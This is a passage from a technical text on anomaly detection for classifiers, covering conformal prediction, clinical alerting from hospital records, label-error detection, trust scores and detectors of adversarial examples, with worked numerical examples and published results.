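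The overall false alarm rate then depends on how common each class is. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 2% of cats and 8% of dogs. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 5%, but if dogs become 90% of the animals, it rises to 7.4%, even though cats and dogs look the same as before.

Guarrera and colleagues simulated such changes in class frequencies for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The false alarm rate varied more as the frequencies moved further from their original values. The deviations were only about one percentage point, but that can add many false alarms when nearly all inputs are normal. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class kept the rate close to the intended 5%.

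This correction works with any score that a detector already computes. However, it controls false alarms among the images that the classifier assigns to a class, and some of these belong to another class. Controlling false alarms among the true members of each class requires a separate test of every possible label.

### A p-value for each class

Conformal prediction provides such a test. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it in the 1990s to turn the output of any model into a set of possible labels with a guaranteed error rate. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) combines it with an estimate of the class-conditional density p(x|y).

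For each class k, they set aside nₖ training examples and estimate the density from the rest. To test whether a new input x could belong to the class, one compares its estimated density with those of the held-out examples:

p-value = (1 + number of held-out examples with a density no higher than that of x) / (nₖ + 1).

A small p-value means that x would be an atypical member of the class. The system keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level α, so it can return one label, several or none.

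Suppose the class has 99 held-out examples and α is 0.05. If x belongs to the class, its density is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 densities. The system drops the correct label only if the density of x is among the five lowest, which happens 5% of the time. This holds even if the density estimate is poor, because the argument uses only ranks.

The argument requires the new input and the held-out examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability fails, for example, if the hospital replaces its scales with ones that give different readings.

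### One label, two labels or none

The table shows the results of applying the method to the two Gaussian classes with α = 0.01, assuming exact densities and very many held-out examples.

| Input | p-value, class 1 | p-value, class 2 | Labels kept | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00006 | class 1 | 0.9997 |
| x = 2 | 0.046 | 0.046 | both | 0.5 |
| x = 10 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | none | 1.0000 |

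The input x = 2 is ambiguous and receives two labels, while x = 10 is novel and receives none, even though one class has a posterior of almost 1 there.

The acceptance region of each class extends 2.58 on either side of its mean, which is also where the joint detector described earlier accepts a pair with that label. So the method in effect pairs the input with each label in turn and tests whether the pair is normal. The two approaches coincide here because the classes are equally common and equally spread out. If one class were rare, a single threshold on p(x,y) would reject more of its members, but the conformal test would still reject 1% of them.

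An empty set does not always indicate novelty. With α = 0.05, the regions shrink to 1.96 on either side of each mean, which leaves a gap between 1.96 and 2.04. The ambiguous input x = 2 falls in that gap, so it receives neither label.

Many conformal classifiers use the posterior p(y|x) instead of the density. In this example with α = 0.01, they would make the same choices as the conditional detector, so x = 10 would receive class 2. With α = 0.05, they would require a posterior above about 0.80, so the ambiguous input would get an empty set while the outlier would still get a label. Hechtlinger and colleagues criticize such methods in general because they are most likely to return an empty set where all classes are equally probable, which is where they should return all of them.

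Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their version on ImageNet, using features from a trained network and a separate density estimate for each of the 1,000 classes. At α = 0.01, all 100 images of random noise received empty sets. At α = 0.5, 11 abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock also received empty sets. An ordinary classifier had assigned seven of these paintings to a class with a probability above 0.5.

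The second result is less impressive than it looks, because α = 0.5 means the system drops the correct label half the time. At that level, the sets for ordinary ImageNet photographs contained 2.7 labels on average, and 25% of the sets were empty.

Estimating each class separately makes it easy to add or remove a class without changing the others. However, the densities are then estimated without regard to which features distinguish the classes.

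### The same false alarms, different misses

A member of class k receives an empty set only if its own label is excluded, so at most a share α of each class causes a false alarm. The guarantee does not limit how many anomalies receive a label, because its derivation assumes nothing about them. Two methods with the same guarantee can therefore differ greatly in how many anomalies they miss.

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, looked for the acceptance regions that give as few labels as possible while still covering a share 1 − α of each class. The answer depends on where one counts the labels. If μ(x) is the weight given to labels at x, the best region for class k contains the inputs for which

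p(x|k) / μ(x)

is above a cutoff. With the same weight everywhere, this is the density method. With weights that follow the training distribution p(x), the ratio is proportional to the posterior. Guan and Tibshirani's own method, BCOPS, uses the distribution of the test inputs, including any outliers among them. It estimates the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish each class from a batch of unlabelled test inputs, then applies the conformal test to the result.

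The three choices were compared on simulated data with ten features. The two known classes differed only in the first feature, with means of 0 and 3. One third of the test inputs were outliers that differed from class 1 only in the second feature. Every method used α = 0.05. Coverage is the share of inputs in a class whose sets included the correct label.

| Each class density divided by | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 | Known inputs with only the correct label | Outliers with no label |
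|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 96% | 97% | 57% | 46% |
| Density of the training data | 94% | 95% | 94% | 20% |
| Density of the test data (BCOPS) | 96% | 97% | 95% | 84% |

All three methods came close to the target coverage of 95%, but the share of outliers they rejected ranged from 20% to 84%. The posterior-based method rejected the smallest share because the outliers looked like ordinary members of class 1 in the only feature that separates the classes.

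The density method often gave known inputs both labels because of the eight or nine irrelevant features. In ten dimensions, the region that covers 95% of class 1 extends to a squared distance of 18.3 from the class mean. A typical member of class 2 is at a squared distance of about 18 from that mean. The difference between the classes accounts for 9 of this, and variation in the irrelevant features accounts for most of the rest. About half of class 2 therefore falls inside the region for class 1.

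On handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 as known classes and 6 to 9 as unknown, BCOPS again did best on the unknown digits. The posterior-based method did slightly better than BCOPS on the known digits, and the density method did worst on both.

The advantage of BCOPS comes from using unlabelled test data that contain the outliers in question, as does that of the learned density ratios in the section on refusal. Guan and Tibshirani also use these data to estimate how many outliers the system misses. The estimate matched the true figure reasonably well on the digits, but the guarantee does not cover it. The estimate also requires that no outliers occur where any known class is most concentrated.

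Wrong training labels can enlarge the regions. If 10% of the held-out animals labelled "cat" are really dogs, a region that covers 95% of the group must include at least half of those dogs. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) studies this problem for BCOPS.

Recent work uses both kinds of score. *MMDCP* (2025) tests each class with a modified Mahalanobis distance, so an input far from every class can receive an empty set. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies the posterior-based version to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events such as supernovae. With α = 0.10, 77.5% of OOD spectra received exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. With α = 0.20, 40% received an empty set, but this doubles the allowed error rate on known classes.

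### When new classes are part of the population

The methods above treat foreign inputs as coming from a separate distribution. In a survey of insects, however, species that nobody has collected yet belong to the same population as the others. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that assuming a single population makes a guarantee about new classes possible.

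An ordinary conformal classifier can never include an unseen class in its prediction set. If half of all new inputs belong to unseen classes, its sets cannot contain the correct label more than half the time, even if the user asked for 90%. Xie and colleagues therefore add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every class absent from the data.

To decide when the joker is unnecessary, they test the hypothesis that the next input belongs to a new class. Without looking at the input, the p-value is

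(1 + number of classes seen exactly once) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of labelled examples. This closely resembles an estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing of the probability of finding a new species. If 49 species in a sample of 1,000 insects occur only once, the p-value is about 0.05. Many such species suggest that others are still missing.

A second version also uses the input's features. It counts only the single examples that resemble the common classes at least as much as the new input does. An insect that closely resembles the common species therefore gets a low p-value, so the system can omit the joker for that insect but keep it for specimens that look less like those species. A separate test can remove all the known labels and leave only the joker.

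The user divides the permitted error α among the two tests and the ordinary conformal classifier. The final set then contains the correct label, or the joker if the class is new, with probability at least 1 − α. Xie and colleagues also propose using the data to choose the division. This may invalidate the formal guarantee, although they report that coverage remained reliable in their experiments.

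Unlike the per-class guarantee, this one limits missed novelties. If the test for new classes has an error allowance of 0.02, at most 2% of all inputs can belong to a new class and have no joker in their set. But if new classes make up only 2% of the inputs, the system could miss every input from a new class without breaking that limit. The guarantee does not apply if inputs come from outside the sampled population, as the leaves and small stones in the stream samples do.

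## Testing a recorded label against the input

A conformal classifier tests every class because the input's class is unknown. Often, however, a label is already recorded, such as the class assigned to a photograph in a dataset, the diagnosis in a hospital record, or a doctor's decision whether to order a blood test. A detector then only has to judge whether that label is plausible for that input. Pairs of an input x and a label y with a low p(y|x) are called conditional anomalies.

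### Unusual decisions in hospital records

Milos Hauskrecht, Michal Valko and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh developed this approach to look for medical errors. Most hospital alert systems use rules written by experts, which take a long time to write and cover few situations. Staff often ignore the alerts because of false alarms. The Pittsburgh researchers instead used past records to learn what doctors usually do for patients in a given condition, so that they could find treatment that was unusual for the patient's condition.

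*Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) describes an early test involving the blood thinner heparin. Heparin causes a dangerous shortage of platelets in about 2% of patients, which an antibody test can confirm. The data described 34,589 states of 3,949 heart surgery patients, and doctors had ordered the antibody test in only 274 of these states. A support vector machine (SVM) learned to separate orders from non-orders. A case was more anomalous the further it lay on the wrong side of the boundary for its recorded decision.

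The researchers created anomalies by inverting recorded decisions. The hospital's existing rule raised 136 true alarms and 1,752 false ones, so 7.2% of its alarms were correct. The SVM raised 84 true alarms and 453 false ones, so 15.6% were correct. At this threshold, the SVM's precision was about twice the rule's, but it found 52 fewer anomalies.

Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, extended the approach to many kinds of decision. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, describe the full system, which used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients:

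1. Divide each patient's record at 8:00 every morning. Everything recorded up to that time describes the patient's state, x, and the orders of the next 24 hours are the labels.
2. Convert the state into features. Each numerical laboratory test gets 28, including its latest value, its recent trend and its difference from the lowest value so far.
3. For each test or drug, train a classifier to predict whether doctors order it, and convert its output into a probability p(y|x).
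4. Score each recorded decision by 1 − p(y|x).
5. Score the same decision again using the next morning's state, and take the smaller of the two scores as the alert score.

The last step removes alerts that are no longer relevant. If an omitted test scores 0.9 on Monday but the patient's new condition lowers that to 0.2 on Tuesday, the alert score is 0.2.

False alarms can add up because the system checks so many decisions. The dataset contained 749 possible orders per patient per day. A system that flagged only one decision in a thousand would raise about three alerts every four days for each patient.

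### How physicians judged the alerts

Valko's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2011), describes the evaluation. Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts, of which 101 concerned omitted laboratory tests, 55 omitted drugs and 66 drugs that doctors had unexpectedly continued. Three physicians assessed each alert, and it counted as useful if at least two of them judged it useful.

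By this standard, 121 alerts (55%) were useful. The share rose from 19% for the lowest alert scores to 72% for the highest. The 2013 journal article, which divided the patients differently between training and testing, reports a range of 25% to 66%. The alert score had an AUROC of 64%, so it separated useful alerts from the rest better than chance but was far from reliable.

The study used only classifiers with an AUROC of at least 68% and considered only the most anomalous cases for each decision. This left 3,768 candidate alerts, from which it selected 222, favouring those with high scores. The physicians did not review a sample of decisions without alerts, so the study cannot show how many errors the system missed.

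Expert opinion was itself an uncertain standard. Agreement between pairs of reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The results were similar in intensive care. *Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2016) used 24,658 patient cases, 16,500 of them for training. In *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, which used a database of the same size, physicians reviewed 250 alerts about omitted drugs and 150 about omitted laboratory tests, and judged 52% of the alerts correct.

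A change in what doctors do is stronger evidence that a system is useful than a favourable review. According to the survey *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Segal and colleagues evaluated an outlier-based system for detecting medication errors and found that it raised few false alarms and led to changes in subsequent orders.

### Spreading labels over a graph

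An ordinary classifier learns from past cases and then judges each new case separately, ignoring the labels of other new cases. The soft harmonic method, which Valko, Valizadegan and colleagues (2011) presented in *Conditional Anomaly Detection Using Soft Harmonic Functions*, uses all the recorded labels together. For a decision with the labels +1 and −1, it works as follows:

1. Make each case a node in a graph and link similar cases. The weight of a link is wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/σ²), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the cases' features and σ sets the scale.
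2. Find a soft label ℓᵢ for every case by minimising

   c Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)² + γ Σᵢ ℓᵢ².

3. Score each case by |ℓᵢ − yᵢ|, the difference between its soft label and its recorded label.

The first term keeps soft labels close to the recorded ones, and the second makes linked cases agree. The third pulls every soft label towards zero, which has the same effect as the extra node labelled 0 described earlier. Setting the derivative to zero gives

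ℓᵢ = (c yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ℓⱼ) / (c + γ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ).

Each soft label is therefore a weighted average of the case's recorded label, its neighbours' soft labels and zero. The neighbours' soft labels depend on those of their own neighbours, so evidence spreads through the graph. A simple nearest-neighbour method does not spread evidence this way and can miss a cluster of wrong labels, because each wrong label matches the labels around it.

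The table shows how γ affects three cases with the recorded label +1. For simplicity, c is 1 and the neighbours' soft labels are fixed.

| Case | Total link weight | Neighbours' soft labels | Score, γ = 0 | Score, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by the other label | 50 | −0.8 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Nearly isolated | 2 | −0.8 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Surrounded by its own label | 50 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

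With γ = 10, the soft label moves from −0.76 to −0.64 for the first case and from −0.20 to −0.05 for the nearly isolated case, so almost no evidence remains against the isolated case's label.

However, γ raises the score of a rare case that has no links. When γ is zero, the case keeps its own label and scores 0, but with γ = 10 it scores 0.91. A score above 1 requires a soft label with the opposite sign, which a case without links can never have, so a threshold above 1 would never flag it.

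Valko and colleagues tested the soft harmonic method on simulated data with known distributions and 3% of the labels flipped. They compared each method's ranking of the cases with the ranking by the true probability of another label. The soft harmonic method ordered 81%, 82% and 63% of pairs correctly on three datasets, compared with 73%, 65% and 61% for the best alternatives. But in Valko's thesis, the soft harmonic method's result on the second dataset is only 64%, and a simpler graph method is more accurate on the second and third datasets. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

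With more than 9,000 equally weighted features in the clinical data, all patients would be about equally far apart, so the researchers gave more weight to features that helped predict the decision. They also rescaled the scores for each of the 749 decisions to a common range, so that one threshold could apply to all. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases, so they replaced the full graph with a smaller one of representative cases.

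Among the 222 alerts the physicians had reviewed, the soft harmonic method ranked useful alerts higher than an SVM or a nearest-neighbour method. A one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around each class separately, had an AUROC below 55%. The researchers had chosen the 222 alerts to cover a range of scores from the earlier SVM method, so the test does not show what the soft harmonic method would have found among the millions of other decisions.

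### Rare inputs with acceptable labels

A detector may wrongly flag rare inputs at the outer edge of a class, as well as isolated ones. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the pair (−2.5, class 1) is at the edge of class 1. A detector with a separate boundary around each class may flag it, even though class 2 would fit far worse. Comparing how well each class fits the input avoids this mistake.

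That comparison is unreliable for isolated inputs, so Valko adds a constant λ to the denominator of Bayes' rule. For a recorded label y and two classes, the anomaly score becomes

p(x, other class) / (λ + p(x, class 1) + p(x, class 2)).

He describes λ as a placeholder for an "everything else" class. The next table applies the formula to the two Gaussian classes.

| Pair | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.001 |
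|---|---|---|
| x = 0, class 2 | 0.9997 | 0.995 |
| x = 2, either class | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| x = 10, class 1 | 1.0000 | 0.000003 |

Without λ, the label "class 1" at x = 10 looks like an obvious error, but with λ its score is almost zero because the input is improbable under both classes. By design, the detector does not flag inputs just for being unusual, so a system that must also catch those needs a second test. λ acts like a uniform background density, so its effect depends on the coordinates chosen for the input.

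Valko tested a graph-based version on points from two overlapping squares, a small one inside a large one, and two tiny groups elsewhere. The 12 true conditional anomalies were in the small square. Only three of the method's 12 highest-scoring points lay outside the small square, and all three were close to it. A nearest-neighbour method found half the true anomalies but also flagged one of the tiny groups. The one-class SVM flagged a tiny group and points at the edge of the small square.

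### Many labels for one input

The clinical system scores each order separately, although doctors rarely prescribe two drugs with the same effect together. MCODE, the method of Hong and Hauskrecht, takes such connections into account. It trains one logistic regression per label, which predicts that label from the input and all the other recorded labels. For an example with d labels, this gives a vector of d probabilities:

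ρᵢ = p(yᵢ | x, all other labels).

The product of these probabilities approximates p(y|x) for the whole set of labels, but it can hide a single wrong label. Suppose one photograph has 100 labels, each with a probability of 0.95. Another has 99 labels with a probability of 0.999 each and one with 0.01. One minus the product is 0.994 for the first and 0.991 for the second, so the first looks more anomalous. The largest value of 1 − ρᵢ is 0.05 for the first and 0.99 for the second, so this measure identifies the suspicious label.

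MCODE therefore keeps the probabilities separate and applies an outlier score to the vector. One option is the local outlier factor (LOF), the neighbour-based density score described earlier. The table gives AUROC values in percent for the earlier experiment with randomly flipped labels.

| Data | LOF on inputs and labels | 1 − product | Largest 1 − ρᵢ | LOF on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
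| Mediamill (video) | 82.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 89.2 |
| Bibtex (text) | 80.7 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| Reuters (text) | 100.0 | 90.3 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Corel5k (images) | 94.7 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| Medical (patients) | 100.0 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Genbase (genes) | 100.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.8 |

The largest 1 − ρᵢ performed at least as well as the product on every dataset, which is consistent with the experiment's use of scattered individual label flips. LOF on the probabilities had the best average rank, but LOF on the raw data ranked almost as well. Much of the success therefore came from comparing each example with its neighbours, with or without a model of p(y|x).

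In a second experiment, Hong and Hauskrecht selected 0.5% of the examples and varied the number of flipped labels in each. Examples with more wrong labels were easier to find. When only one label was wrong, most methods did poorly on the precision-recall measure, which is sensitive to false alarms when anomalies are rare.

### Estimating how often annotators confuse two classes

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, looks for wrong labels in the dataset used to train the classifier. A network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it confidently, so the method only uses predictions for examples left out of training. It splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, predicts the classes in the remaining part and repeats this until every example has a prediction. Then it does the following:

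1. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over the examples with the given label j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
2. Count an example with given label i as truly belonging to class j if its predicted probability of j is at least tⱼ. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out.
3. Arrange the counts in a table of given labels against estimated true labels, and rescale each row to match the number of examples with that given label.
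4. Use the entries off the diagonal to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag the most suspicious examples for each pair of classes.

Each class has its own threshold because a classifier can be more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs. If the classifier gives an animal labelled "cat" a 0.75 probability of being a dog, the animal counts as a dog. But a 0.8 probability of being a cat is too low for an animal labelled "dog" to count as a cat, because real cats usually get higher values.

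If 400 animals have the label "cat", the method might count 340 as cats and 20 as dogs, and leave out 40. Rescaling the 360 counted animals to 400 gives an estimate of about 22 mislabelled dogs. The table of these estimates is also a joint distribution, but of given and true labels instead of inputs and labels. The method assumes that the chance of a particular error depends only on the true class. This assumption fails if annotators mistake small dogs for cats more often than they do large dogs.

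Also in 2021, Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used confident learning to search ten widely used test sets for label errors. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected ones. The researchers estimated that, on average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The estimates were 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, about 6% for both CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet validation set, and 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

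Such errors limit how precisely one can compare good classifiers. In the earlier experiment with two rejection scores on CIFAR-10, the error rates on accepted images were between 0.65% and 0.68%. The estimated rate of wrong labels is almost as high, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct predictions.

### Why a low posterior may not mean an error

An improbable label can be correct. Suppose that among patients with certain symptoms, one in 1,000 has a rare disease, and clerks wrongly record that disease for another one in 1,000. Half of the records that name the disease are then correct, but even a perfect model of p(y|x) gives them all the same probability, 0.002. Separating the correct records from the wrong ones requires more information about the patients or the clerks. Unusual treatment can likewise be ["intended and justified"], as *Identifying deviations from usual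 medical care using a statistical approach* points out.

Large datasets contain more of these exceptions. The clinical test set had about 15.5 million recorded decisions. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being a justified exception, about 15 would occur. Therefore, Valko's formal definition of a conditional anomaly requires a lower probability as the sample grows.

The score 1 − p(y|x) also fails to distinguish ambiguous inputs from clear ones whose recorded label is improbable. If ten dog breeds are equally plausible for a blurred photograph, the score is 0.9 for any of them. A clear photograph gets the same score if its recorded breed has a probability of 0.1 and another breed has 0.9. Subtracting the recorded label's probability from that of the most probable alternative gives 0 for the blurred photograph and 0.8 for the clear one, so only the clear one gives a reason to replace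 the label with a particular alternative.

Systematic errors are the hardest to find because the model learns them as normal. If clerks record 60% of ponies as dogs, a model fitted to their records gives ponies a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "horse". The correct label then has the higher anomaly score. More records of the same kind only reinforce the wrong proportions. Holding examples out of training does not help either, because the remaining examples contain the same error. Similarly, if nearly all doctors in a hospital omit a useful test, a detector would treat the omission as normal and might flag the doctor who orders it.

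Finding such errors requires some labels from a more reliable source. To use these labels directly in the soft harmonic method, Valko and colleagues suggest giving verified cases a very large value of c, which fixes their soft labels at the verified values. The verified cases then influence the soft labels of similar cases, and can outweigh the wrong labels if they are numerous or similar enough.

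## Testing a predicted label against the input

The label may also come from a classifier, which can be wrong. The classifier's own posterior is weak evidence against its prediction because, with K classes, its most probable label adds at most log K to the surprise of the input. If a network labels a dog as a cat with probability 0.99, the label adds only 0.01 nats.

The softmax probability tends to be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones, so it can reveal many mistakes, but not those with a high probability. Calibration rarely helps, because the usual methods rescale the probabilities without changing their order. A better check needs other evidence, such as the input's distance to labelled examples or the features in earlier layers of the network.

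### Distance to the predicted class and to its nearest rival

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, check a prediction against the training examples. Their trust score works as follows:

1. In each class, discard a share α of the examples, choosing those with the lowest density as judged by the distance to their nearest neighbours.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
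3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class, and divide it by the distance from step 2.

If the nearest cat is at a distance of 4 and the nearest dog at 2, the prediction "cat" has a trust score of 0.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The method needs nothing from the classifier except its prediction, so it works with any kind of classifier.

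The table shows it for the two Gaussian classes, N(0,1) and N(4,1), with α = 0.05 and unlimited training data. The remaining examples fill the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 for class 1 and from 2.04 to 5.96 for class 2.

| Input and prediction | Distance to predicted class | Distance to other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, class 2 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2, either class | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
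| x = 10, class 2 | 4.04 | 8.04 | 1.99 |

The score exposes the wrong label at x = 0 but, like the posterior, supports "class 2" at x = 10.

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for data in which a class is more probable than another wherever it is closer by some fixed margin. If that margin is 20% and there is enough training data, a score below about 0.8 means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a score above about 1.25 means that it agrees. A prediction can still be wrong when the two agree, since even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time at x = 2.

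Jiang and colleagues ranked the predictions of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five small benchmark datasets. The trust score identified right and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. It also beat a ratio that compares the two nearest classes without using the prediction, although discarding outliers may explain part of that difference. On a digit dataset, the trust score's advantage over confidence shrank as the network became more accurate.

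The trust score performed much worse on larger image datasets. It brought little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the researchers call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

Distances become less informative when inputs have many features unrelated to the class. If each example from the two Gaussian classes had 1,000 further features distributed as N(0,1), the average squared distance would be 2,002 between members of the same class and 2,018 between members of different classes. The corresponding distances would differ by only 0.4%. A network's later layers remove much of this irrelevant variation, but distances between their features are affected by the network's errors. If the network gives a dog the features of a typical cat, the dog's nearest neighbours will be cats and the wrong prediction will get a high trust score.

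### Unusual features as a sign of mistakes

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, tested whether misclassified images have unusual features. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training images:

p(z) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(z; mⱼ, Vⱼ).

The mixture has 100 or 1,000 components, each with its own weight πⱼ, mean mⱼ and covariance Vⱼ. The fitting procedure places them without using class labels. A low p(z) at test time is a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

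Misclassified test images tended to have lower densities. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (rank test, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³), but with thousands of test images, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For PixelCNN, a density model of the pixels, the same test gave p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵, even though its densities for correctly and wrongly classified images were almost the same.

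The mixture was not clearly better than the posterior at finding ordinary mistakes. It did about as well as calibrated softmax probabilities on a Wide ResNet with 80% accuracy, but worse than them on a DenseNet with 73% accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that the less accurate network was also less overconfident, which would make its probabilities more useful for finding mistakes. The mixture did better than two more flexible density models fitted to the same features, a variational autoencoder and a flow.

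The mixture was more useful for images from outside the normal data. With the Wide ResNet and house numbers from SVHN, its AUROC was 81%, compared with 79% for calibrated probabilities and 76% for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which measures the distance to the nearest class in feature space. With the DenseNet, the AUROC was 96% for the mixture, 81% for calibrated probabilities and 94% for the Mahalanobis detector.

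The mixture ignores the predicted label, so it tests the features alone rather than the features and label together. It can assign low density to inputs between classes, where mistakes are common, but it cannot detect a wrong label on a typical input.

Shao and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes by moving each test image's features towards higher density and classifying them again. This raised the DenseNet's accuracy only slightly, from 72.7% to 73.4%, because it also introduced new mistakes.

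### An altered dog with the label "cat"

Ruff and colleagues use an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it, to illustrate why normality should be a joint distribution. A photograph of a dog with barely visible changes is still a normal photograph, so its p(x) may be unremarkable. But if the classifier outputs "cat", the photograph and that label should be anomalous as a pair. This pair resembles (0, class 2) in the two-class example, except that here the classifier's posterior favours the wrong label.

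Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, turn this idea into a test. They expect an altered image to be typical of its true class and atypical of the predicted class in at least some layers of the network. Their method, JTLA, uses a set of normal labelled images that the network did not train on:

1. At each layer, find the k labelled images whose features are closest to those of the test image, and count how many belong to each class.
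2. Compare these counts with the counts expected for normal images that the network assigns to the same class. The difference is T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ/eᵢ), where kᵢ is the observed count for class i and eᵢ is the expected one.
3. Convert T into a p-value, the share of normal images with the same prediction whose T is at least as large.
4. Combine the p-values from all layers by adding their logarithms.
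5. Repeat the procedure for every class that could be the true one, using normal images of that class for comparison.

Suppose images predicted as cats usually have nine cats and one dog among their ten nearest neighbours, while real dogs have one cat and nine dogs. An altered dog image might have two cats and eight dogs. Its T is 13.6 compared with predicted cats but 0.4 compared with real dogs.

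The anomaly score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the highest combined p-value among the other classes, and the denominator is the combined p-value of the predicted class. The values in this table are invented.

| Image | Best other class | Predicted class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog, predicted "dog" | 0.001 | 0.5 | −6.2 |
| Altered dog, predicted "cat" | 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.2 |
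| Foreign image, predicted "cat" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

A foreign image may fit no class, in which case the ratio does not show how unusual it is. Raghuram and colleagues therefore use only the p-value of the predicted class for foreign images. But in their experiments, including the other classes clearly improved detection of altered images.

JTLA was tested against two standard attacks, PGD and CW, at the settings that produced the smallest changes. The PGD attack changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives average precision in percent, which is higher when fewer normal images rank above altered ones.

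| Layers used | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits only | 63.5 | 91.4 | 74.0 | 96.6 |
| Last three layers | 68.5 | 93.9 | 74.7 | 96.6 |
| All layers | 73.8 | 96.3 | 77.1 | 96.6 |

Earlier layers added useful evidence in three of the four cases. The exception was CW on CIFAR-10, where the logits alone did just as well.

JTLA also outperformed five earlier detectors in almost all the main tests on altered images. One of these, by Lee and colleagues, performed well in some cases and failed in others. Unlike JTLA, it does not test the predicted label, because at each layer it measures the distance to the nearest class, whichever class that is. If an altered image of a dog still looks like a dog at some layer, the distance there is small and does not help detect the alteration. Lee and colleagues' detector also needs altered images to train its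 layer weights, whereas JTLA needs only normal images.

This training made the results depend on the attack. When Lee and colleagues' detector was trained on CW and tested on PGD, it was among the best on CIFAR-10, but JTLA was better on SVHN. When trained on PGD and tested on CW, it did not perform well on any of the three datasets. But it clearly beat JTLA on foreign images after being trained on examples of outliers. The outliers in the test mostly came from classes it had not been trained on.

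### A nearly perfect joint model that accepts the wrong label

A more accurate joint model does not necessarily solve the problem. If the model puts little probability on wrong pairs, any region where it is confidently wrong and also gives a high density must be small. But Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which about half of the inputs lie close to such a region.

In their example, two equally common classes have inputs in d dimensions:

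- Class 1 has a small share a of its inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. The rest fill a thin shell around the ball, from radius 1 to 1 + Δ.
- Class 2 has a much smaller share b in the ball, and the rest lie between radius 2 and 3.

The model describes class 2 perfectly. Its only error is to spread class 1 evenly over the ball and the shell together.

Suppose d = 200, Δ = 0.1, a = 0.001 and b = 0.00001. The ball and shell together have 1.1²⁰⁰ (about 190 million) times the volume of the ball alone. The model therefore gives class 1 almost no probability inside the ball, and even the tiny share of class 2 outweighs it.

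| Region | True posterior of class 1 | Model's posterior of class 1 | Model's p(x), relative to the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 1,900 |

Almost half of all inputs lie in the shell, and a change of at most 0.1 moves any of them into the ball. The best label for the altered input is still class 1, but the model now predicts class 2 with a probability of 0.9995. The input's density p(x) and joint density p(x,ŷ) both rise about 1,900-fold. A marginal detector therefore scores the altered input as more normal than the original, and so does a joint detector that uses the model's own prediction.

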